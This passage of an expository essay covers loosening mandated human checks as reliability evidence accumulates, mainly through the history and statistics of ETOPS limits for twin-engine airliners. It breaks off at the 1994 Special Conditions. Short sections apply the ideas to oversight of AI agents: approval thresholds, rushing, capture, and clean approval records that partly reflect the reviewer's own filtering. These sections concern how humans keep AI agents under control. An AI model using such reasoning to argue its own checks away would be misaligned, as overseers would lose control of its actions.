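# Relaxing mandated human checks on a record of reliability: twin-engine airliners, new drivers and AI agents

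## What it means to relax a check on a track record

Some safety rules require a person to approve, inspect or attend an operation, or forbid the operation outright, and then loosen as evidence of reliability builds up. The best-known example is the limit on how far twin-engine airliners may fly from an airport. In 1985 a twin in the United States normally had to stay within 60 minutes of one, at the speed it could hold on one engine. Today some twins may fly more than five hours away. European regulators approved the Airbus A350-900 with an option of 370 minutes, as Van Wagenen reported in *EASA Certifies A350 XWB for Up To 370 Minute ETOPS* (2014). The 60-minute limit is still in the US rules, and an airline needs permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to exceed it, under the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008).

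Licensing authorities do something similar for new drivers, as do factory inspectors for suppliers and state regulators for driverless cars. Each starts from either a ban or a mandated check, meaning a human approval, inspection or presence that a rule requires before or during an operation. Someone then has to decide how good a record must be to justify relaxing the ban or check.

### The parts of a scheme

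The FAA's 1985 circular *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes*, which opened the longer routes, is a short example of a whole scheme for relaxing a check. It starts from the existing restriction, the 60-minute limit, and then defines which failures to count. The FAA counted every engine shutdown in flight, whatever the cause, including those where the pilot turned the engine off. The rest of the scheme depends on this definition. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim has no meaning without a definition of failure, a statement of operating conditions and evidence. For AI systems, they would count an unauthorized action as a failure even when the result is correct.

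A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, the amount of activity over which failures are counted (engine-hours, miles, prescriptions). The FAA normally wanted 250,000 engine-hours from the world fleet of a given airplane and engine, and 12 consecutive months of experience from the airline applying. Pan and colleagues note that AI operators rarely record exposure, so a list of incidents gives no failure rate, since ten failures could come from a thousand actions or from ten million.

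A loosening step is one defined reduction of the check, granted when stated conditions are met. The 1985 step raised the limit from 60 minutes to 120. A tightening rule defines when the check comes back. The circular was vaguer about this. If reliability fell below "an acceptable level", the responsible FAA office was either to make the airline fix the problem or to withdraw the permission. A rule with no numerical threshold works only if an official is willing to act.

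A scheme for relaxing a check also sets out who keeps the record and who decides. For twin-engine airliners, engine makers, airplane makers and airlines supplied the data, a group of FAA specialists assessed it, and two FAA directors had to agree before an airline could start flying under the relaxed rule. These roles matter in any scheme because the party that wants the looser check usually holds the data.

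### Four grounds for loosening

The simplest ground for relaxing a check is elapsed time. Graduated driver licensing, which lifts limits on new drivers in stages, relies on it heavily. A date is easy to administer, but a learner who hardly drives reaches it as soon as one who drives every day. The FAA saw this problem with its own 12-month waiting period, and allowed for a longer wait where an airline had made unusually few takeoffs or had not yet done any heavy maintenance.

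A measured record consists of failures relative to exposure in real operation, which engineers call service experience. It is harder to fake just by letting time pass. Most of the statistics below concern this ground for relaxing a check.

Testing puts the system through conditions that someone has chosen. Before granting approval, the FAA sent its own people on a validation flight, on which the airline had to cope with the loss of an engine and of engine-generated electrical power, unless it had already done so in a simulator. A test can stage an emergency that might not occur in years of service, but only if the testers thought of it. Regulators differ on how far tests can replace experience in service, even for the same airplane. The Europeans offered 370 minutes on the A350 before it entered service, while Airbus' *FAA approves A350 XWB for beyond 180 minutes ETOPS* (2016) describes an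 FAA approval for 300 minutes, with 370 to follow once the type had more service experience.

The last ground is comparison with whatever the new arrangement replaces. The FAA wanted twin-engine airplanes to be as safe on long routes as the three- and four-engine airplanes already flying them. For an automated system, the obvious comparison is with the person whose judgment it would replace, which can be a modest standard. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, gave the example of robotic surgery, where human error is common enough that a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk. This comparison requires someone to have measured the human failure rate on work of the same difficulty.

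Most schemes mix these grounds. The 1985 circular used all four.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a system has run n times without a failure. How bad could it still be? If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. A large p makes such a record unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce so clean a record less than 5% of the time, which puts the largest surviving value at

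(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For continuous activity, n is the number of hours or miles instead of runs.

| Runs without a failure | Rule of three | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
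| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.299% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.00999% |

People with good records tend to be disappointed by the failure rates those records cannot rule out. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a major blood-vessel injury. Depending on the series, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. Taneja and Weber (2026), who work for Pheo, a company that makes a gate for software that acts on its own, make the same point about such software in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*. They criticize the common habit of trusting a type of action after ten clean approvals, which are too few to distinguish a system that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. Lowering the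 upper bound on the failure rate to 5% takes 59 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.5% takes 598.

Greater confidence requires more clean runs. At 99% the bound is 4.6/n instead of 3/n, as in the tables of required clean runs that *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reproduces for safety engineers. A single failure raises the 95% bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the system needs over 50% more runs to bring the bound back down to its earlier level.

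The bound is the highest failure rate that the record does not rule out, and the most likely rate may be far lower. After ten clean runs, someone who began with no view about the failure rate should put the chance of failure on the eleventh at about 8%, by Taneja and Weber's calculation, well below the bound of 25.9%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that the bound can backfire when people use it as an estimate in later decisions. For instance, a regulator who compares a machine's upper bound with a human's average is comparing a worst case with a typical one, and may keep a check that does more harm than good.

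### Independent trials, unchanged conditions, noticed failures

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent, but failures often cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives some of the reasons. A driverless car may meet a sudden change in conditions and make one mistake after another, or a first error may corrupt a program's internal state and cause the next. A thousand runs down the same easy stretch of road are much weaker evidence of reliability than a thousand varied ones. Salako and Zhao also found cases where a spotless record should give an assessor less confidence than a record with some failures, because a few isolated failures are evidence that failures do not come in bursts, and a spotless record does not provide that evidence.

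The rule also assumes that future conditions will match those of the record. Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment. Moving or modifying the product weakens the old evidence, and even a repair can introduce a new fault. For AI systems, Pan and colleagues treat evidence as out of date once the model, its tools or the documents it draws on change, until someone has retested whatever the change affects. Old evidence may keep part of its value. In a worked example for driverless vehicles, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes (2026)* finds that 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting can replace about 120 in the new one, assuming the new setting is no harder.

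Loosening a check changes the conditions that produced the track record. Taneja and Weber point out that a record of human-approved actions contains only the actions a reviewer let through. If the reviewer was catching bad actions, the clean record partly reflects the reviewer's work and doesn't directly measure what happens once the reviewer leaves. They know of no way to solve this problem from the approval record alone. It is probably the most serious objection to loosening a check on the basis of a record, and it is strongest where the check works well.

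Finally, someone has to notice the failures. If people spot only half of them, the bound doubles, from 3/n to 6/n. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that cheap computing had made very long test runs possible, so the doubt had shifted to whether the tests would reliably detect a wrong answer. Failures also have to be recorded in enough detail. If software decides when a driverless car should intervene, an assessor most needs to know whether each failure was a needless intervention or a missed danger, and a log that records only "failure" omits this. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that assessors who try to use such logs cautiously can still end up dangerously optimistic.

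### Why schemes count precursor events

The failures that matter most are too rare to measure directly from a track record. The FAA wanted the chance of losing both engines from independent causes to be no more than 1 in 100 million per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take 300 million flight hours without a double failure, equivalent to a thousand airplanes flying continuously for 34 years. The FAA asked for 250,000 engine-hours, which is 125,000 flight hours on a twin. Even without a double failure, that record could not rule out a rate about 2,400 times the FAA's limit.

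Driverless cars present the same difficulty. *Certified Control (2021)* cites 275 million miles as the distance needed for 95% confidence that they kill no more often than human drivers, who cause about one death per 100 million miles. At the time, the driverless car company Waymo had claimed 20 million miles. The safety standard IEC 61508 lists the failure-free hours needed for various claims about software, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

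So regulators count a precursor event, a less serious and more frequent failure that can lead to the disaster. For a twin-engine airliner, it is the shutdown of one engine. If an engine shuts down once in 20,000 hours, a record of 250,000 engine-hours would contain about a dozen shutdowns, enough to estimate a rate and watch its trend. If the two engines fail independently, the chance of both failing in the same hour is 1/20,000 squared, or 1 in 400 million. Halving the shutdown rate cuts that risk to a quarter. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), a proposed rule, used the same squaring in its risk model. A longer diversion raises the risk of a double failure because the second engine has more time to fail.

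All of this depends on the link between the precursor and the disaster. Squaring the shutdown rate is wrong if one cause can stop both engines, such as bad fuel or the same maintenance mistake made twice. The shutdown rate also doesn't measure the risk of disasters that begin elsewhere, such as a fire in the cargo hold, which the 1985 circular named. The circular also said that no single measure could establish reliability.

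### AI agents, rushing and capture

An AI agent is a system, built around an AI model, that carries out tasks by looking up information, running software tools, planning several steps ahead and changing things in the digital or physical world. An approval threshold is the level of risk, value or irreversibility above which an agent's action needs human approval, so raising it is a loosening step. Some actions may always need approval. Taneja and Weber sort agents' actions into 33 classes and never let 13 of them, including deleting a code repository, run unattended, reasoning that a good record does not make an irreversible action reversible.

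These schemes can go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. Rushing means loosening a check before there is evidence to justify it, whether by cutting the required exposure, accepting a weaker kind of evidence in place of exposure, or taking the next step before failures from the last one have had time to appear. Capture means that a scheme comes to serve those it checks because they control the metric, the data or the decision. A captured scheme can move slowly and meet every formal condition. Capture does not require bad faith, since the firms under scrutiny often understand the technology best and a regulator short of staff has good reason to rely on them.

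## Twin-engine airliners: longer routes for fewer engine shutdowns

The 60-minute limit dates from 1953, when airlines still relied on piston engines. It covered airplanes with two or three engines and followed older rules with the same purpose. In 1936, an airline flying twin-engine airplanes had to show that its route had landing fields at least every 100 miles. DeSantis (2013), in *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*, a legal history of ETOPS, explains why regulators cared about the number of engines. A piston engine of 1952 failed about once in 4,000 hours, and more powerful ones failed more often, so four smaller engines were safer than two big ones, even apart from the benefit of having spare engines.

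### How the limit moved

Jet engines have fewer moving parts than piston engines, and they did not become less reliable as they grew. The FAA exempted three-engine airplanes in 1964 but kept the limit for twins, few of which could cross an ocean anyway. Then Airbus introduced the A300, a wide-body twin, and from 1976 some airlines flew it across the North Atlantic under a looser international guideline of 90 minutes, measured at the speed with both engines running. Eastern Airlines, which had agreed to buy several A300s, asked the FAA for a similar allowance. In 1977 the FAA allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean, mainly because the area had many airports, good communications and mild weather.

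The limit became expensive for airlines after the Boeing 767 entered service in 1982. DeSantis cites an estimate that a flight from St. Louis to Paris cost $56,000 in a 370-seat Boeing 747 and $30,000 in a 767 with 190 passengers. The cost per seat was about the same, but an airline with only 190 passengers no longer needed a 747. Trans World Airlines (TWA) flew the first ETOPS passenger flight, from Boston to Paris, on February 1, 1985. It stayed within 75 minutes of an airport, and eleven FAA representatives on board watched the engine readings. The circular allowing 120 minutes followed in June.

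| Year | Limit for twins | Where | Highest shutdown rate for the airplane and engine, per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 60 minutes | Everywhere | None set |
| 1977 | 75 minutes | Caribbean | None set |
| 1985 | 120 minutes | Approved routes | None at first, later 0.05 |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | Approved routes | 0.02 |
| 2000 | 207 minutes | North Pacific, when 180 is unworkable | 0.02 |
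| 2007 | Above 180 minutes | Mostly named remote regions | 0.01 |

The FAA wrote in its 2003 proposal that it had approved airplanes under the first circular without a defined reliability standard. Under what it called a "fix all problems" approach, the manufacturer had to correct the cause of every engine problem that turned up in service. The move to 120 minutes therefore relied on engineers' judgment, and the numerical ceilings came with the 1988 revision, although DeSantis dates the 0.05 ceiling to the first circular.

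### One approval for the airplane, another for the airline

Before an airline can use a longer limit, the manufacturer must obtain approval for the combination of airplane and engine, and the airline must obtain approval for its own operation.

The FAA first examines the airplane's design, and the preamble to its final rule (FAA, 2007) lists the main conditions. A twin needs at least three independent electrical generators. Aviation Today's *Safety ETOPS Revisited* (2003) pointed out that one of them can be the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that supplies electricity. If the design depends on that unit, the unit has to start after several hours in the cold at high altitude. Fire suppression in the cargo hold has to last for the longest diversion plus 15 minutes, in case the airplane must circle or try again to land. The FAA also examines ice protection, cabin pressure, communications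 and flight controls.

It then reviews the service record, normally 250,000 engine-hours, though it may accept fewer if other factors compensate. Engineers work out the cause of each shutdown and each other significant failure, and the corrections go into a document that every approved airplane must comply with. A combination with a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, or one in 50,000 hours, could qualify for 180 minutes. One with a rate of about 0.05 could qualify for 120 minutes if the listed corrections were expected to bring it down to 0.02, so approval at 120 minutes relied partly on a forecast. After a year of service at 120 minutes, the combination could be considered for 180.

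A record of 250,000 engine-hours is weak statistical evidence. Even with no shutdowns, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.012 per 1,000 hours, above the 0.01 that the FAA now wants for the longest routes. The FAA compares its ceiling with the measured rate, so five shutdowns in 250,000 hours would meet the 0.02 standard, even though the true rate could be as high as 0.042 at 95% confidence. The list of repairs and the monitoring after approval have to compensate for this uncertainty.

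Under the 1988 circular, an airline needed 12 consecutive months of experience with the airplane and engine before it could fly at 120 minutes, and another 12 months at 120 before it could fly at 180. The FAA could shorten these periods or accept equivalent experience. Approval also required mechanics to carry out an extra check before each long flight and track how much oil the engines used.

Early experience showed that a good engine also needed good maintenance. An FAA official admitted being "a little surprised" by the number of engine problems in the first six months of ETOPS, according to DeSantis. In three cases, poor maintenance left an engine short of oil, and the crew had to shut it down. One engine leaked because mechanics had not tightened an accessory on its gearbox.

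Since the Boeing 777, manufacturers have also been able to win approval through design work and testing before an airplane has any service experience.

### The chance of losing both engines

A short calculation shows what the shutdown ceilings achieve. It is an illustration and not the FAA's own model. Suppose each engine shuts down r times per hour, independently of the other, and the diversion time is D hours. With two engines running, a first shutdown happens about 2r times per flight hour. The chance that the remaining engine fails during the D hours to the airport is about rD. Multiplying the two gives

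double shutdowns per flight hour ≈ 2r × rD = 2r²D

For a piston twin, r is 1/4,000 and D is 1, so the result is 2 × (1/4,000)², or one double shutdown in 8 million flight hours. DeSantis gives this figure as the historical rate. Because the match is exact, his sources at Boeing had probably calculated the rate this way instead of counting accidents. A fleet of 200 such airplanes, each flying 2,500 hours a year, would average one double shutdown every 16 years.

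| Case | Shutdowns per engine-hour | Diversion time | Double shutdowns per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piston twin at 60 minutes | 1 in 4,000 | 1 hour | 1 in 8 million |
| 120 minutes at a rate of 0.05 | 1 in 20,000 | 2 hours | 1 in 100 million |
| 180 minutes at a rate of 0.05 (not allowed) | 1 in 20,000 | 3 hours | 1 in 67 million |
| 180 minutes at a rate of 0.02 | 1 in 50,000 | 3 hours | 1 in 417 million |
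| 240 minutes at a rate of 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 4 hours | 1 in 1.25 billion |

Going from 120 minutes to 180 would have raised the risk by half if the permitted shutdown rate had stayed at 0.05. The FAA cut that rate to 0.02 at the same time, so a twin at 180 minutes works out to be about four times safer than one at 120.

The formula overstates the risk by placing the airplane at its farthest point from an airport for the whole flight. It also understates the risk, because it treats the second engine as no more likely to fail after the first shuts down, even though that engine then has to work harder.

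The FAA allowed for the changing distance in the model behind its 2003 proposal. It multiplied the length of the route, the average distance to an airport and the square of the engine shutdown rate. A typical 180-minute route of 5,500 nautical miles, with an average distance to an airport of 800 miles and a shutdown rate of 0.02, scored 5,500 × 800 × 0.02² = 1,760. At a rate of 0.01, a route of the same length would have the same score with an average distance of 3,200 miles. The FAA concluded that at 0.01 the risk of two independent failures was too small to justify limiting the distance.

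### When one cause stops both engines

Around 2003, twin-engine airliners made about 1,000 ETOPS flights a day worldwide. If each lasted eight hours, the formula for 180 minutes and a shutdown rate of 0.02 would predict one independent double shutdown in roughly 140 years. Yet both engines had trouble on several flights within two years. Defense Daily listed a Malaysia Airlines 777 that lost oil from both engines in December 1999 and a United Airlines 767 that briefly lost power in both while climbing away from Hawaii in March 2001. In August 2001, an Air Transat Airbus A330 ran out of fuel over the Atlantic because of a leak, and the crew glided it to a landing in the Azores.

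Squaring the shutdown rate leaves out these failures. Suppose one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine. At a rate of 0.02, that adds a double failure every 25 million flight hours, about 17 times the risk from independent failures. (Defense Daily made the same assumption but got a factor of 1,668, which does not follow from it.) Halving the shutdown rate cuts the risk from independent failures to a quarter but only halves the risk from shared causes, so shared causes account for more of the remaining risk as engines improve.

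In its 2003 proposal, the FAA named three threats as the biggest on long flights, for airplanes with any number of engines: a single cause that disables several engines, a failure that spreads from one engine to another, and running out of fuel. An Eastern Airlines L-1011 had nearly lost all three engines because the same installation mistake was made on each, so the FAA's precautions included a rule that no one person should service more than one engine at the same time. The 2007 rule added an alert that warns the crew of low fuel while there is still enough to reach a diversion airport.

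### Monitoring after approval

Once an airplane and engine are approved, the manufacturers track the shutdown rate across every airplane of that type, on long and short routes, and each airline tracks the rate for its own fleet. Counting only shutdowns in the remote part of each flight would provide too little data. DeSantis reports that by 1987 one General Electric engine model on the 767 had shut down 27 times, but never in the remote part of a flight. The rate is a 12-month rolling average, so a shutdown in June counts until the following June.

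The FAA showed that a single shutdown can put a small airline above a limit of 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for a whole year. A fleet of ten twins, each flying ten hours a day, builds up 73,000 engine-hours in a year, so one shutdown gives it a rate of 0.014. A fleet of 100 builds up 730,000 engine-hours and can have seven shutdowns while staying under the limit.

Chance alone will often produce that result. If the small fleet's true rate is exactly 0.01, it will average 0.73 shutdowns a year, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.73), or about 52%. The large fleet, at the same true rate, would exceed the limit in about 45% of years, so fleet size makes little difference at that rate. Size matters far more when an airline's true rate is below the limit. At a true rate of 0.005, the small fleet would still exceed the limit in 31% of years, and the large one in about 3%. A small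 fleet can also look better than it is. At a true rate of 0.02, twice the limit, it would have no shutdowns in 23% of years.

Airlines and manufacturers feared that regulators would withdraw permission whenever the shutdown rate exceeded the limit. The FAA promised not to revoke an airline's approval solely because of a high rate. The airline has to investigate each shutdown and report what it is doing to prevent another. If more shutdowns suggest that the remedy is failing, the FAA considers further action, but it takes into account that a small fleet may need a year to bring its average down. It can shorten the permitted diversion time or revoke the approval if it finds a common or systemic fault in the airline's ETOPS program. It may also act on a single serious event, even if the airline's rate is well within the limit.

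This is sensible because the small-fleet figures are so noisy, but it leaves a great deal to the FAA's willingness to act. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, asked how far above the limit a rate would have to go before the FAA acted, and what would happen then. The FAA explained the different rates in the rule but gave no such figure. For the world fleet, the FAA asks the manufacturers for corrections and can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order that may require repairs or withdraw the approval. In 2018, it cut back the permission of some Boeing 787s.

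Tightening the rules had become harder in another way. Until 1990 the FAA kept adding to the list of compulsory corrections as new problems appeared, and airlines objected to paying for upgrades that nobody had consulted them about. After that it added requirements only through airworthiness directives. When the FAA set up a working group in 2000 to turn its ETOPS policies into a regulation, it required any proposal for stricter requirements on existing approvals up to 207 minutes to include data defining the unsafe condition. Members who wanted a precaution against a problem that had not yet occurred would have had little data to offer.

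### What counts as a shutdown

Because so few events are counted, the definition of a shutdown matters a great deal. Many of the comments on the 2003 proposal were requests to count fewer events or to soften the consequences of a high rate. Continental and United Airlines worried about counting events in which the crew had never shut the engine down. Continental also pointed to modern engines that detect a flameout and relight themselves.

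The FAA accepted part of this. It excluded automatic relights from the count because regulators had already certified the engines to relight automatically. It also excluded failures on the runway before liftoff and cases where an engine keeps running but stops giving the desired thrust. If a pilot switches an engine off and on again in the air, the event counts, even if the engine then runs normally for the rest of the flight. Some in the industry had argued against counting such events.

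Because the official rate excludes engines that are still running, there is an incentive to idle a faulty engine rather than shut it down. A pilot who sees a warning of metal chips in the oil would normally shut the engine down as a precaution. Idling it instead keeps the event out of the statistics, and the flight may continue as planned. Defense Daily described the practice as prevalent and warned that it could raise the chance of a catastrophic failure. Idling also has a legitimate use, since the engine can still supply electricity, cabin air and de-icing. The magazine proposed tracking a second rate that adds idled engines to shutdowns. This would have taken little effort, and it would have shown whether the official rate was falling because engines were more reliable or because crews were handling the same faults differently.

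Boeing also wanted the exposure figure to count only hours in flight. The FAA kept the broader engine-hours because the industry had recorded them since 1985 and would have had more work if it switched.

### Objections up to the 1988 step

When Boeing first proposed longer flights for twin-engine airliners, FAA Administrator Lynn Helms replied that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he allowed them. He worried mainly that an engine could break apart and force the airplane down to altitudes where ice forms. The other engine might then be unable to keep the airplane flying, power the electrical and hydraulic systems and melt the ice all at once. His objection led Boeing to improve the airplane by adding sources of electrical power, including a fourth generator driven by a hydraulic motor, and fire suppression in the cargo holds. Helms reportedly changed his mind before leaving office in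 January 1984. The generator and fire-suppression requirements are still among the conditions for approving longer flights.

A representative of the British Air Line Pilots Association argued that the change would amount to allowing single-engine passenger flights over water, when regulators did not allow them even over land. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations later backed conditions much like Boeing's, but wanted them applied to three- and four-engine airplanes too. It treated the existing safety of those airplanes as the minimum.

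McDonnell Douglas, another manufacturer, called extended flights by twins a "totally new risk" and argued that economic gain could never outweigh the consequences of moving too early. It had no long-range twin to sell at the time, and Boeing had the opposite interest. Boeing cited lower accident rates for twinjets built since 1970 than for jets with three or four engines, according to AOPA's *Turbine Pilot*. It also compared newer twins with first-generation four-engine jets such as its own 707. This second comparison reflects decades of progress in design as well as the number of engines, so it is weak evidence on whether two engines are enough.

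Sprogis (1990), in *Continuing the Etops Debate A Philosophy of Safety Overview*, asked why manufacturers had not put the more reliable engines on new three- and four-engine airplanes, which would then have had both reliable engines and extra ones. The FAA's standard required twins only to match the safety of the airplanes already flying the long routes, so airlines could take much of the benefit of better engines as lower costs instead of extra safety. Whether that trade was fair is a policy question that shutdown rates cannot settle.

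*A review of extended-range operations by transport aircraft* (Simpson and Ausrotas, 1987) also criticized the scheme. The FAA Administrator had requested the study, which was done for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). DeSantis recounts Simpson and Ausrotas's objections. The limit assumes still air, but a strong headwind could lengthen a diversion by 20% or more, so 120 minutes could become 144. Cargo fire suppression at the time lasted little more than 120 minutes. They found no clear statement of how anyone was assessing the risk, and thought the international risk models lacked rigor. The FAA did not require airlines to practice a diversion on one engine, although airlines that did so voluntarily had found problems. Simpson and Ausrotas remarked that passengers might be aboard the first time a crew flew the procedure for real.

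The study was complete in April 1987, but the FAA released it only in April 1988, after at first resisting a Freedom of Information Act request from the Air Line Pilots Association. By then, work on a 180-minute limit was well under way. Manufacturers and airlines wanted it partly because the 120-minute limit did not allow flights from the mainland to Hawaii. In 1987 Jerald Davis, an FAA official, had said that the record needed to grow, since no combination of airplane and engine had reached a million hours. In January 1988 three 767s diverted within four days, two of them on ETOPS flights. In February the new Administrator, Allan McArtor, told his staff to speed up the work and finish by the fall. *Aviation Week & Space Technology*, a trade magazine, wrote that the FAA was under strong pressure from manufacturers who wanted bigger markets.

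The process was rushed in that the FAA set the deadline before its staff had finished their assessment, and the public saw the critical study late. But the FAA did not reduce the exposure it asked for, and the circular it issued in December 1988 required a lower shutdown rate and a further year of experience. Airlines also had substantial service experience at 120 minutes. From May 1985 through December 1986, they made about 13,000 ETOPS flights and reported 25 events, six of them more than 60 minutes from an airport. American Airlines received the first operational approval for 180 minutes in 1989, with a shutdown rate of 0.019 on one version of the 767 and no shutdowns on the other.

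In March 2003, a United Airlines 777 lost the use of one engine over the Pacific. It diverted to Hawaii, flying for 177 minutes on the other engine against headwinds, and landed safely.

### 207 minutes and the 2007 rule

In February 1999 the Air Transport Association, the US airlines' trade body, asked for a 15% extension to the 180-minute limit. The first circular had let airlines extend the 120-minute limit by the same percentage, to 138 minutes, which opened all the usual North Atlantic tracks. The FAA dropped that option in 1988 and restored it in 1994.

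The case for 207 minutes rested on North Pacific weather. An airline can plan on diverting to an airport only if the forecast there is good enough before departure. When forecasts ruled out the airports within 180 minutes, the airplane had to take a different route, often farther from other airports. The FAA's *207-Minute Extended Range Operations With Two-Engine Aircraft (ETOPS)* (2000) relied on a United Airlines study of more than a year of weather, in which the excluded airports turned out to be usable when the flight would have needed them. The longer limit would have helped on about 10% to 15% of departures.

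Of the 44 comments the FAA received, 32 supported the request. Airbus and the Allied Pilots Association, a pilots' union, led the opposition. The union argued that bad weather forced a different route on only a few days a year, and that the request's real purpose was to help Boeing sell the 777 as a replacement for older airplanes with three or four engines. Both opponents feared that remote airports would close if twins no longer depended on them. The FAA denied that marketing had played any part and replied that most flights would still use the 180-minute airports.

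The FAA began its defense by noting that most commenters were in favor, but this is weak evidence of safety because many of them stood to gain. The weather data came from an airline that wanted the change. Still, the FAA narrowed the request by limiting 207 minutes to the North Pacific, to flights that could not meet the 180-minute limit, and to airplanes like the 777 with equipment such as satellite communications. European regulators later argued that these flights should meet a shutdown rate of 0.01. The FAA kept 0.02 because it regarded them as 180-minute operations with an occasional exception.

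The FAA then asked a working group for rules that would go further. More than 50 representatives of airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions, regulators and families of accident victims took part, and in 2003 the FAA published the group's proposal largely unchanged. FlightGlobal observed that it reversed the old system, since modern twins might fly almost anywhere while many older airplanes with three or four engines would face new restrictions.

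The final rule of 2007 allows twins to go beyond 180 minutes if the airplane and engine have a shutdown rate of 0.01 or less. European regulators preferred a sliding scale, from 0.014 for a three-hour diversion to 0.01 for ten hours. The FAA chose one figure so it would not have to reassess the engines each time a manufacturer sought a longer limit. The maximum now depends on the airplane's most time-limited system, such as its fire suppression. Permission above 180 minutes mostly applies to particular regions, and airlines must still plan to stay within 180 minutes where they can. The FAA's 2008 guidance explains that longer diversions potentially add risk, so airlines should not use the extra time merely because it is available.

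The rule also applied to passenger airplanes with more than two engines when they fly over 180 minutes from an airport. Their operators objected that 35 years of safe flying proved this unnecessary. The FAA responded with evidence of dangers that extra engines do not remove. Cargo fires happen about once in 10 million flight hours, over 40 times the rate that the formula above gives for a double shutdown at 180 minutes. In a Boeing study of a 16-hour flight, a four-engine airplane that lost cabin pressure between about 7 and 12 hours after takeoff would not have had enough fuel to reach either end of its route at low altitude. But the FAA dropped the special maintenance program for these airplanes and exempted all-cargo flights outside the polar regions.

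Engine problems cause a minority of diversions. The working group put them at about a quarter, and in Boeing's figures for its own twins, shutdowns accounted for fewer than 10%. Defense Daily argued that the other causes deserved as much attention. Smoke from an electrical fire can bring down an airplane within tens of minutes, and a passenger having a heart attack also needs to land quickly. Limiting engine shutdowns doesn't help in either case if the nearest airport is three hours away.

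### Did ETOPS halve the shutdown rate?

The FAA credits ETOPS with reducing engine shutdowns as well as permitting longer flights. In 2007 it wrote that before 1985 it had considered a shutdown rate of 0.02 the best the industry could achieve. Rates had since fallen to 0.01 or lower, which the FAA attributed to better designs and aggressive maintenance by manufacturers trying to keep the world fleet under the ETOPS limit.

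Shutdown rates did fall, but the size of the ETOPS effect is less certain. The figure of 0.02 was the rate the FAA expected to be possible, so comparing it with later results does not compare two measured rates. In the same document, the FAA said that measured rates had fallen to less than half those of the 1980s. But engines had been improving long before ETOPS. The FAA required jet engines to be overhauled every 1,000 hours in 1958, and by 1968 the interval was 8,000 hours. Some of the later decline would probably have happened anyway. The ceiling also selects for good engines, because combinations with poor records are not approved. And a count of shutdowns that leaves out idled engines may fall faster than the number of faults.

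The way the scheme worked provides better evidence. Engineers had to find the cause of each shutdown, and the FAA could require the repair across a whole fleet. The engine manufacturer Pratt & Whitney told airlines to inspect for the frayed wires, missing clamps and loose nuts that had stopped engines on ETOPS airplanes. According to DeSantis, United Airlines applied ETOPS maintenance to its four-engine 747s, which did not need it, and reported far fewer shutdowns. This is the closest thing to a test outside the scheme, but it comes from only one airline reporting on its own work, and other improvements may have been made at the same time.

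Airlines also had a financial motive to prevent shutdowns. At a seminar in the early 1990s, airline staff put the average cost of a shutdown at $850,000, while an industry study estimated the annual profit on an airplane at about $639,000. Once shown which repairs worked, airlines might have made many of them without any rule. ETOPS probably sped up the improvement by making the causes of shutdowns known and making access to valuable routes depend on the shutdown rate. But the published figures don't show that ETOPS was responsible for the whole halving of the rate. A fairer estimate would require comparing shutdown rates for the same engine models on airplanes inside and outside the scheme, but ETOPS maintenance quickly spread to airplanes outside it, such as United's 747s.

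## The Boeing 777 and 787: approval before service, and a permission cut back

Boeing designed the 777, a large twin-engine airliner, for ocean routes, but the usual requirement for service experience would have kept it off many of them for about two years. Two rivals had more engines, three on the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 and four on the Airbus A340, so airlines could fly them across the Pacific on delivery, as DeSantis points out.

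Pratt & Whitney had already lost a sale because of the wait. Qantas needed to start long flights quickly and turned down the company's PW4000 engine because it was about a year short of the required hours. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Boeing Gets Critical Boost For Its Two-Engine 777 Jet*, securities analyst Bill Whitlow said of the 777's prospects in the Pacific, "No ETOPS closes that market." Two Boeing managers had earlier played down the stakes in The Seattle Times' *Boeing's 777 Will Be Tops When It Comes To Etops*, while explaining why a lower European limit would not hurt sales. They wrote that only one busy route in the world, from the US mainland to Hawaii, required 180 minutes, though the longer limit would shorten many other routes.

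Boeing began studying alternatives to service experience in 1988, and the next year it decided that every new twin should be ready for 180 minutes on its first day in service. The FAA had reason to be wary, because two engine makers had already proposed early approval and neither engine had met expectations, although one had a very low shutdown rate at first. In 1990 Tony Broderick, an FAA associate administrator, said he would not sign a contract that depended on the 777 getting 180 minutes "out of the box".

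### What the FAA wanted in place of a record

The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) replaced the service record with five elements, none of which the agency considered sufficient by itself.

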